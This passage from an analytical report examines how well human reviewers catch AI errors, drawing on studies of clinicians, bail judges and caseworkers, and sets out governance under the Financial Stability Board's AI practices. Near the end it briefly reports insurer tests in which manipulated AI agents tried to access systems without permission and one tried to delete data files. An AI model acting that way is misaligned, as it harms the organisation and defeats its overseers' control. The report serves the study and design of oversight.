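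People adjust their thresholds, though not necessarily to the right level. When what they are looking for is rare, they tend to miss more of it and raise fewer false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) treats this "prevalence effect" as a bias to correct. Some adjustment is sensible, since the formula also requires stronger evidence when errors are rarer, but adjusting is dangerous if the rare errors are the ones that matter most. Fear of blame can also raise the threshold.

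### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors will together miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their misses are independent. But two caseworkers usually look at the same screen after the same training, and some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so together they will probably miss more than 16%.

If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrong proposals and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 28%, of them. Of 1,000 wrong proposals, the second reviewer then catches 120 that the first missed, compared with 240 if their misses were independent.

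The second reviewer will also wrongly override some correct proposals. The effect depends on who can override:

- If either reviewer can override alone, they correct 72% of errors but spoil about 7.4% of correct proposals, assuming that their wrong overrides are also correlated at 0.5. With the worse system, this leaves about 944 wrong decisions, compared with 850 for one reviewer.
- If both must agree to override, they correct only 48% of errors but spoil just 2.6% of correct proposals, which leaves about 756.

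The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match works like the first arrangement, because either of them can block the match. That makes sense if acting on a false match is much worse than missing a genuine one.

Taking a majority vote among more people can increase the share of errors missed. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss an error, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it.

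### How many people review takes

Reviewing 10,000 claims a week at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours. That is the full working time of about 45 caseworkers on 37.5-hour weeks, with no allowance for leave, training or breaks. Having two people review every claim would take almost 90 caseworkers.

A ten-minute review may not be very thorough. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates reviews of American food benefit claims before payment. In one state's programme, experienced caseworkers spent less than five minutes on a case when checking only its income figures, and exercises suggested that broader reviews would take about 7.5 minutes. The simulation assumes ten minutes for each category of information, such as earned income or housing costs, and a 50% chance of correcting any errors in that category. Checking all 12 categories would take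 two hours per claim, and the benefits agency would need more than 500 caseworkers.

The review time needed to prevent each error rises steeply as the AI improves. The agency spends about 11 hours of review for each wrong decision it avoids with the worse system and the original threshold, and about 120 hours with the better system, even when the threshold is well placed.

An agency can save time by reviewing only some claims, or by telling reviewers where to look. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, an AI flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that differs from the payslip, and reviewers check the flags on the riskiest cases first. In states where both approaches reached the target error rate, choosing cases by risk score alone typically cost about seven times as much as also using the flags.

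That advantage depends partly on the assumptions that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. The simulation also has no wrong overrides, so a false flag wastes a reviewer's time but never leads them to change a correct claim to a wrong one. As the benefits agency's figures show, leaving out *f* can make review look much better than it is.

### What the formula leaves out

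An average error rate can obscure rare, catastrophic errors. Suppose one proposal a week would do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors, for instance by cutting off a severely ill person's income. If caseworkers have a 60% chance of stopping it, they prevent, on average, as much harm each week as 600 ordinary errors would cause. That outweighs the 370 ordinary errors they add with the better system. However, the 60% is an average for all errors, and caseworkers may be much better or worse at catching this one.

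The agency would also find it hard to show that such errors are rare enough to ignore. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* explains that when a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. It takes about 2,995 error-free cases to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000, or three weeks of the agency's claims, to show that it is below one in 10,000. Even that may be too few, because claims with payslips from the same employer are not really independent.

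A caseworker who reads only the file cannot find a job that the claimant never mentioned. If 30% of errors leave no trace in the file, *h*, the share of all errors that the caseworker corrects, cannot exceed 70%, and a caseworker who corrects 60% of all errors must be catching 86% of the visible ones. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, AI flags alone bring between 14 and all 27 of the high-error jurisdictions below the error rate at which they would have to pay part of the benefit costs, depending on which errors the simulation treats as detectable.

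**Reviewers who improve the AI.** The formula covers a single week, but corrections can also help engineers fix the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct individual outputs from those who look for patterns across many outputs and have the system retrained or redesigned. Halving the worse system's error rate would remove 500 wrong proposals a week, more than three times the number of wrong decisions the caseworkers prevent. Review that has no benefit this week could still be worth paying for if it leads to a fix like that.

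But engineers should not train the system on every override. Someone first needs to find out which overrides were right, because with the better system four out of five are wrong, and the system would learn mainly from the caseworkers' mistakes. Epping and colleagues likewise warn that a consistent bias in human labels can become a bias in the AI trained on them.

### What reliability demands of a supervisor

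To catch more errors without wrongly overriding more correct decisions, the caseworkers need greater sensitivity, and the most direct way to improve it is probably to give them independent information. Suppose they could see employers' tax records that the system does not use, and this raised their sensitivity from 1.9 to 3. They could then correct about 75% of errors while wrongly overriding only 1% of correct proposals. With the better system, wrong decisions would fall from 200 to 148 instead of rising to 231.

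Information is useful only to someone with the skill to interpret it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses human review of AI-built software, recommends that reviewers be able to do the task unaided and that organisations regularly test this ability with planted faults. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that such testing is expensive and may need repeating when the system or staff change. But a checklist, they add, can record someone as trained without showing that they catch errors. Tests should also include correct proposals because, as Peh and colleagues note, scoring only the errors people catch rewards them for being suspicious of everything.

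Supervisors also need enough time to use their information and skill. The agency should measure how long a competent caseworker takes to examine the evidence, then set the caseload accordingly. If it sets the caseload first and divides the available minutes by it, each claim may get four and a half minutes, however complicated it is.

Finally, supervisors cannot set a sensible threshold unless the agency tells them how often the system is wrong and which errors do the most harm. Lijo tested how an understated error rate affects an AI reviewer checking another AI's drafts, each containing nine figures. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but a caseworker who hears only that the new system is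 "highly accurate" has a similar reason to stop checking.

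## How well people catch AI errors in practice

So far, we have assumed for the sake of the arithmetic that the benefits agency's caseworkers correct 60% of the system's errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct proposals. Many experiments on real people compare how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do when they see the AI's answer before deciding. These experiments do not measure the two rates separately.

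### Human and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

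| Performance of human and AI together | *g* |
|---|---|
| Compared with the human alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| … in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| … in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |
| … when the human alone beats the AI alone | +0.46 |
| … when the AI alone beats the human alone | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but an organisation would have made fewer mistakes by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better. People and AI together performed worse on decisions with a fixed set of options, such as whether to pay, reduce or refuse a benefit claim, than on creative tasks.

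The last two rows matter most for supervision. One research team tested the same set-up on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

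Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. As of October 2026 their data covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35).

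Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. An agency that compared its caseworkers' performance with and without the system, as most of these experiments did, would probably see an improvement but would not learn whether the system alone would have done even better.

Results varied widely between the experiments behind both averages, and participants were often doing a task with AI help rather than looking for the AI's mistakes. Outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone is also the most demanding of three standards that Gaube and colleagues set out for oversight. A supervisor can be useful just by taking over when the system fails, or by catching its bad outputs.

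### When the AI gets worse without telling anyone

A supervisor is supposed to be especially useful when a system that used to work well stops working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 48 participants, who classified heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. Of these, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors, though the researchers call them all physicians.

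For each of 40 recordings, participants received a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers chose the recommendations themselves, but told participants that the system was 96% accurate. The recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

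Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal, so someone who ignored everything and guessed would have scored about 50%. (On a yes-or-no question, a system that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, provided that somebody notices.)

In the first block, participants made almost twice as many errors as the AI would have made alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, so they corrected some of its errors, but they did worse than people who judged the same recordings without it. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed a change. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

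Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Schlicker and colleagues expected this approach, called *cognitive forcing*, to help, but it made no difference overall. In the last block, those who judged first ended up with 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't suggest a benefit.

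This group's first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so tiredness and harder recordings cannot explain much of the decline. Instead, participants often abandoned correct first answers. They also lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI, possibly because they believed the 96% figure and concluded that the mistakes were their own.

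Real malfunctions would usually be subtler than a fall to zero. Doctors would also have the patient in front of them, with a pulse, a medical history and other clues, although they might be rushed or tired. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a hospital would miss, but it is good evidence that skilled reviewers can keep working during a serious malfunction without noticing it.

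### A diagnostic AI that cannot advise without a doctor

In the heart-sounds experiment, people had to work with whatever answer the AI gave them. Google researchers, by contrast, have tested a system they designed around the supervisor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. It drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A doctor then edits the drafts and decides whether to send the message or follow up with the patient directly. The doctor can read the full conversation next to the draft, on a screen the researchers designed with ten physicians.

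Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They also consulted two groups of human clinicians working under the same rules, one of early-career doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Twenty experienced doctors reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had written them, and independent doctors rated the results before and after review.

| Who wrote the draft | Most likely diagnosis correct | Scenarios in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis |
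|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 82% | 4 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63% | 10 of 60 |
| Early-career doctors | 53% | 12 of 60 |

The reviewers improved better drafts less often, as the meta-analyses would suggest. Their edits to g-AMIE's drafts made the diagnosis worse in 13 scenarios, more than three times as many as they improved. Vedadi and colleagues caution that reviewers may have been editing for other purposes, such as billing, and that reviewers and raters may simply have disagreed about some cases.

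The researchers did find that reviewers could consistently correct one kind of error, which was invented or misreported details of what a patient had said. g-AMIE sometimes made these errors, about as often as the human clinicians did. A reviewer can check these details against the transcript, while a disputed diagnosis is often a matter of one doctor's opinion against another's.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The reviewers still found it mentally demanding, perhaps because g-AMIE's notes were long. The arrangement may be a good way to use scarce doctors, and it leaves a doctor accountable for the advice. It is much less clear that the doctors made the diagnoses more accurate. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, and a stronger model would probably leave doctors even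 less to improve.

### Judges who override risk scores

Many American judges receive an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk before deciding on bail and are free to ignore it, so their decisions offer a way to study human supervision in practice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one.

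It is hard to measure whether these overrides helped, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores, so that a judge would not look less accurate just for being more lenient.

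On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court or rearrest among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the information it used. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled put more on demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges were also influenced by irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk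 defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to show the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation from a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 75% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not. Seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

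The two findings are compatible. The tool in Dane County recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while judges who had not seen its recommendation imposed it in a quarter. Some of the judges' advantage may therefore have come from being more lenient. Angelova and colleagues removed this advantage by holding the release rate constant, so they measured only how well each judge identified risky defendants. Judges could be good at correcting an algorithm that is too severe overall but bad at identifying the individuals for whom it is wrong. The two studies also covered different places and tools.

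People sometimes override a tool to serve a goal other than accurate prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts Stevenson and Doleac's study of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. That looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but many people regard youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The judges used the scores less over time, and the improvement in public safety that the tool's designers expected never came. The judges also tended to depart from the tool's advice by giving Black defendants longer sentences, which is much harder to defend than leniency towards the young.

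Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, with little sign that judges rely on them too much. A warning about automation bias would therefore have been the wrong advice for most of these judges, who needed to override the scores less, or at least choose their overrides better.

### Why reviewers follow a wrong answer

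*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists had the reverse problem. The 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

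The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The last column gives the break-even error rate that follows from these figures.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 28% |

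This is a fairly clear case of automation bias. The radiologists could see each image for themselves, but a wrong suggestion still led even the most experienced group to a wrong answer more than half the time. The researchers chose the cases and made errors far more common than they would be in a usable product, so a hospital should not assume the break-even rates apply to it. Experience clearly helped, mostly by making radiologists better at resisting wrong suggestions, since all three groups did about equally well with correct ones.

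Several mechanisms could produce such results, and they call for different remedies.

*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could explain the selective attention that Sterz and colleagues warn about. Judging before seeing the AI's answer should prevent anchoring, but the heart-sounds experiment suggests that this would not solve the whole problem, because participants who had already formed a correct opinion still gave way to the AI. They seem to have deferred to it as an authority.

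The way a system presents its output can also affect its influence. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding an explicit bail recommendation to a risk prediction changed Kentucky judges' decisions even when the prediction stayed the same. The benefits agency's system proposes a decision on every claim. A screen that only pointed out a mismatch between the payslip and the claim form might leave caseworkers freer to reach their own conclusions.

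Falling vigilance is a different problem, because the reviewer never considers the evidence. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war research that found even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She also observed that designers who considered people unreliable still left them to monitor the machine, an irony that Sterz and colleagues note in AI oversight.

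Reviewers outside courtrooms can also be too sceptical of AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. This rate fell only slightly when they had help from an AI system that correctly flagged every severe case. Most of the errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements suggests a milder problem, and the cardiologists apparently trusted that measurement over the AI.

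### Do supervisors lose their skill?

Bainbridge's other irony is that operators need more skill than usual to take over from a failing machine, because the situation is abnormal, but their skills fade over the years without practice. Current operators may also be relying on skills they learned before automation, which their successors will never have a chance to develop.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel performed without it. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in unassisted colonoscopies was 22.4%, HMP Global Learning Network reports, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

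The study did not assign patients at random, so those who had a colonoscopy without AI after it became available may have differed from those who came before. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, because other factors might have influenced the result.

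A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

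| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant gain or loss of skill in either group after the AI was removed. The Norwegian trial is somewhat more convincing because it was designed to follow the same doctors through each phase. But it was small, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so it could easily have missed a modest loss. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

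Neither study can show whether doctors who train with AI from the beginning will become as good as those who trained without it, and this may be the more serious worry for supervision. The same worry applies to the benefits agency, whose current caseworkers learned by deciding claims themselves. Someone hired next year may only ever approve the AI's proposals.

### What has helped, and what has not

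**Explanations** are a popular remedy, on the theory that people will spot a bad answer if they can see the reasoning behind it. Across the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The 2026 review found larger gains over people working alone when a generative AI's answers came with explanations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. An explanation that made people accept more of a good AI's answers would raise their accuracy even if it didn't help them notice the bad ones.

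**Judging first** had some support before the heart-sounds experiment. Its researchers cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. The approach may work for some tasks and not others. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that reviewers who keep making their own diagnoses may also keep their skill, though each case would take longer. The benefits agency could try judging first on a sample of claims, which would at least show how often caseworkers abandon a correct answer.

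**Training and experience** give mixed results. Experience protected radiologists from wrong suggestions but made no difference in the heart-sounds experiment. Judges' years on the bench did not distinguish the skilled from the unskilled. Angelova and colleagues think courts might improve overrides by teaching judges which additional facts to consider, such as whether a defendant could afford bail, but they did not test this. Teaching people what information the algorithm lacks seems more useful than a general warning that it can be wrong.

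Public scrutiny did not improve bail judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow algorithmic recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

**Dividing the work** between the human and the AI looks more promising. In most experiments, each decides the whole case, and the human then chooses between the two answers. They could instead handle different parts of the case. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain over the better of the human or the AI alone was not statistically significant. By 2026 there were more, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that arrangements with some division of labour did better, both against people alone and against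 the better of the human or the AI alone. They caution that these experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### When review adds accuracy

Review seems most likely to make decisions more accurate when the reviewer is better than the AI at those cases or knows something the AI doesn't. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds improved its answers. A minority of judges improved on the risk score by making good use of facts it didn't include. Doctors could correct g-AMIE's account of a conversation because they had the transcript. When people have only the same information as the AI and are worse at using it, as with the fake hotel reviews, they usually make the result worse.

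For the benefits agency, this argues against sending every claim to a caseworker who sees the same documents as the system and has four and a half minutes to review them. Caseworkers could add more by phoning an employer about a strange payslip, or by handling unusual households for which the system has few precedents. The agency should also expect some caseworkers to be much better than others at correcting the system. If 10% of them make overrides that improve on the system's decisions and 90% do not, an average for the whole office will hide that difference, and it would make sense to give the difficult cases to the 10%.

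An agency can test which situation it is in. It can have caseworkers decide a few hundred claims without the system, let the system decide the same claims, and have another group review the system's proposals in the usual way. Experts with plenty of time can then establish the right answers. If the reviewed decisions are no better than the system's own, the agency may still want caseworkers so that someone can answer to the claimant, but it should stop counting on them to catch the system's errors. The agency would have to repeat the test after each major update to the system.

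## What governance demands: assigned roles, records and independent checks

The benefits agency can retest its caseworkers after each major update only if someone there knows the system has changed, and vendors don't always tell their customers. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists unannounced model changes among the risks of buying AI from outside suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, released it as a draft for comment in June. An unannounced change could double the system's error rate without changing how the caseworkers' screens look.

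To manage its AI, the agency needs to know which systems it runs and who may stop each of them. It also needs to check whether the systems, and the people who review their output, stay within the limits it has set, and to have evidence that would convince an outsider such as a state auditor. Disciplining a caseworker for a wrong refusal doesn't meet any of these needs. A more accurate system doesn't meet them either, because a system with a 2% error rate this year may make more errors next year.

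### One override, from caseworker to board

Suppose the system again reads a two-month payslip as one month's pay and proposes a refusal, but this time the caseworker opens the payslip and overrides the proposal. The claimant receives the money. For the agency to learn anything from the override, the information has to travel further:

1. The software logs the proposal, the override, the version of the system and the caseworker's reason, which is that the payslip covers two months.
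2. An analyst sorts the month's overrides by reason and finds about 30 a week like this one.
3. The risk committee asks how many of these errors the caseworkers miss. If they catch 60%, as in the earlier arithmetic, then 30 overrides mean about 50 misread payslips and 20 wrongly refused households a week. Staff reread a sample of approved refusals and find that the estimate is about right.
4. The board learns that wrong refusals exceed the limit it set. It forbids refusals based on payslip income until engineers fix the fault, and it finds the money to reopen old cases.
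5. Engineers add a rule that holds any refusal based on a payslip covering more than a month, and managers change the caseworkers' instructions. If the fault is six months old, the agency has about 520 households to find and pay.

The caseworker helped one household. The other 520 depend on the log and on the people who read it.

Any of these steps can fail. A caseworker in a hurry may choose "other" from the list of reasons, or may correct the income figure by hand. The system then produces a new, correct proposal, and the log contains no override. When the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, the caseworkers in the earlier example make 1,050 overrides a week, of which 450 are mistakes. Thirty overrides with a common cause are easy to miss among these unless someone is assigned to sort them. The committee may see only the overall override rate, which would barely change. The board may approve a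 new rule that never reaches the software, because only the vendor can change it and the contract doesn't require the vendor to.

The log also omits any error that caseworkers missed, so the analyst can't find those errors by sorting overrides. The agency therefore needs somebody to recheck approved decisions as well, including those that nobody questioned.

### What a board can do

Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight draws on research about company boards, including work by Cullen and Brennan (2017). Cullen and Brennan also distinguish a third activity, monitoring, which means following what managers do, and they found that boards cannot achieve all three.

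The benefits agency shows why. If its board meets every three months, the agency decides about 130,000 claims between meetings, so the directors can't control individual refusals. They also can't monitor the caseworkers directly, and hear about them mostly from managers, who may prefer to pass on good news. If the directors approved refusals themselves, they would be poorly placed to judge whether those approvals were any good.

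The FSB's draft gives boards a more realistic job. Boards set the organisation's *risk appetite*, meaning how much risk of each kind it is willing to take, and may prohibit some uses of AI, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas. They provide enough money and skilled staff, regularly reconsider whether the approach still makes sense, and decide what information managers must send them.

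That last duty may matter most, because a board can only react to what it sees. The FSB's suggestions include reports on failures and audits, and figures on time saved and how many staff use the AI. A board that received only the time savings would not know that 20 households a week were being wrongly refused.

### Three lines of defence and effective challenge

Between the caseworkers and the board, banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into *three lines of defence*. The agency could copy the arrangement:

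- The benefits department, which uses the system, manages the risk from day to day. It sets caseloads, maintains the controls and reads the override log.
- A separate risk office keeps track of AI across the whole agency and makes its own assessment of each system.
- Internal auditors check whether the department and the risk office are doing what they claim to do.

The division is meant to prevent people from checking their own work. The FSB recommends that risk management, testing and audit stay separate from the teams that develop AI, and that the people doing this work have the skill and standing for *effective challenge*. In 2011 guidance on the models banks use, US banking regulators described effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get things changed, and wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

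These conditions resemble those that Sterz and colleagues set for an individual supervisor, but they apply to a whole office. Suppose the benefits department claims that its caseworkers catch 60% of errors. The risk office could challenge this effectively if it knew how to test the figure, would not be penalized for finding a lower one, and could delay the system's next expansion until the department responded, rather than only write a memo.

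In one of the FSB's examples, checks led a large international bank to postpone a machine-learning model it had built for its trading business and keep its existing non-AI model. The bank had expected the new model to perform better, but in tests it did not do so consistently, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use.

Independent checkers can also delay the use of AI. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers about what was holding back their use of AI. Participants said that cautious risk functions could delay new systems, but disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. It may have reflected a shortage of AI skills and a wish to be able to prove compliance to regulators. Several participants also thought that firms could not keep validating models in the traditional way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs,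 as generative AI spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results and on limiting what systems can do.

This seems right for the benefits agency too. Its risk office could test the system on 500 payslips covering unusual periods and count the mistakes, even though it could hardly trace how a large model turned a scanned payslip into a proposed refusal.

### Inventories, logs and the risk that remains

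The risk office can only test systems it knows about, so the FSB recommends an inventory of AI uses. Each entry would include the system's purpose, the underlying model, permitted and prohibited uses, known limitations, test results, and who is accountable for what. It would also list dependencies on other systems and suppliers, so the agency would know what to recheck when a vendor replaces a model. According to the FSB, some large banks keep a central inventory in dedicated software that tracks approvals and unresolved problems. Some banks that use less AI use a spreadsheet.

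The inventory should include minor tools. The FSB distinguishes how important a use of AI is to an organisation from how much harm it can do, and an unimportant system can still be dangerous. For example, a tool that only files incoming post can cause a wrong refusal and reveal private information if it attaches one claimant's payslip to another's claim.

For generative AI, the FSB suggests recording which instructions and model version the system was using, so that engineers can restore an earlier configuration. When a vendor controls the instructions and model version, the customer needs a contract that guarantees timely information about them. Some firms may also log the model's written reasoning to help explain its outputs, although this reasoning does not always match the process that produced them.

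The FSB also wants institutions to assess each use of AI twice, once for its *inherent risk*, before any controls, and once for its *residual risk*, after them. This is useful for human supervision because the organisation has to state how much the supervisors help. If the agency's AI is wrong on 10% of claims, the caseworkers in the earlier arithmetic reduce the share of wrong decisions to 8.5%. If the AI is wrong on 2%, the caseworkers increase it to 5.7%. A risk register that just listed "human review" as a control would imply that the residual risk was lower in both cases.

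### How the FSB would check the checkers

In its tenth practice, the FSB calls human oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and contrasts this with oversight that exists only to satisfy a formal requirement. The draft describes several forms of oversight, including approval of every decision, intervention when needed, high-level command over autonomous systems, a "kill switch" and a right of appeal for customers. Firms would choose among them based on risk and technical feasibility.

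Some of this advice puts too much trust in human approval. The FSB suggests that having a person approve every decision may suit situations where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. But the experiments discussed earlier give no general reason to expect that a person's approval will make an AI's decisions more accurate.

The FSB recommends that firms assess whether their overseers are effective, track overrides, and use them to improve both the AI and the oversight. Firms should reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. The people who monitor a system in use should not be the ones who designed it. Firms should also investigate reviewers who always approve what an AI agent recommends, or who override it so often that something must be wrong with the agent.

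Approval rates need careful reading, however. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, and a perfect caseworker catches every error and never overrides a correct proposal. There is about a 13% chance that a day's 100 claims would contain no errors, so a day without overrides is not suspicious. A week of 500 claims without overrides would be suspicious, because the chance of no errors is about one in 25,000. But a caseworker who overrode ten claims a week at random would have about the same override rate as the perfect one. The agency can tell them apart only by checking whether the overrides were right.

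The final version of the practices came out on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that there are still 12, all still voluntary, with more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. DIGIT also describes a life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

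The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", reasoning that agents do not think like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. That was probably wise, because much of managing employees relies on their understanding what their manager meant and caring about their jobs.

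### Firms that doubt the human in the loop

Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables had already said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, also run a consortium with members from banks, technology companies and universities. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' view that human-in-the-loop oversight may come under increasing strain as firms adopt agents and use them in markets. Members debated whether such oversight was sufficient. One thought that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, instead of just its outputs.

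Some members also questioned kill switches, since switching off one system might interrupt payments across the financial system. The benefits agency would face a smaller version of this problem. If stopping the AI meant that nobody received benefits for a fortnight, the person with authority to stop it might well hesitate. So besides giving someone that authority, the agency needs a plan for deciding the week's 10,000 claims without the system, and should rehearse it.

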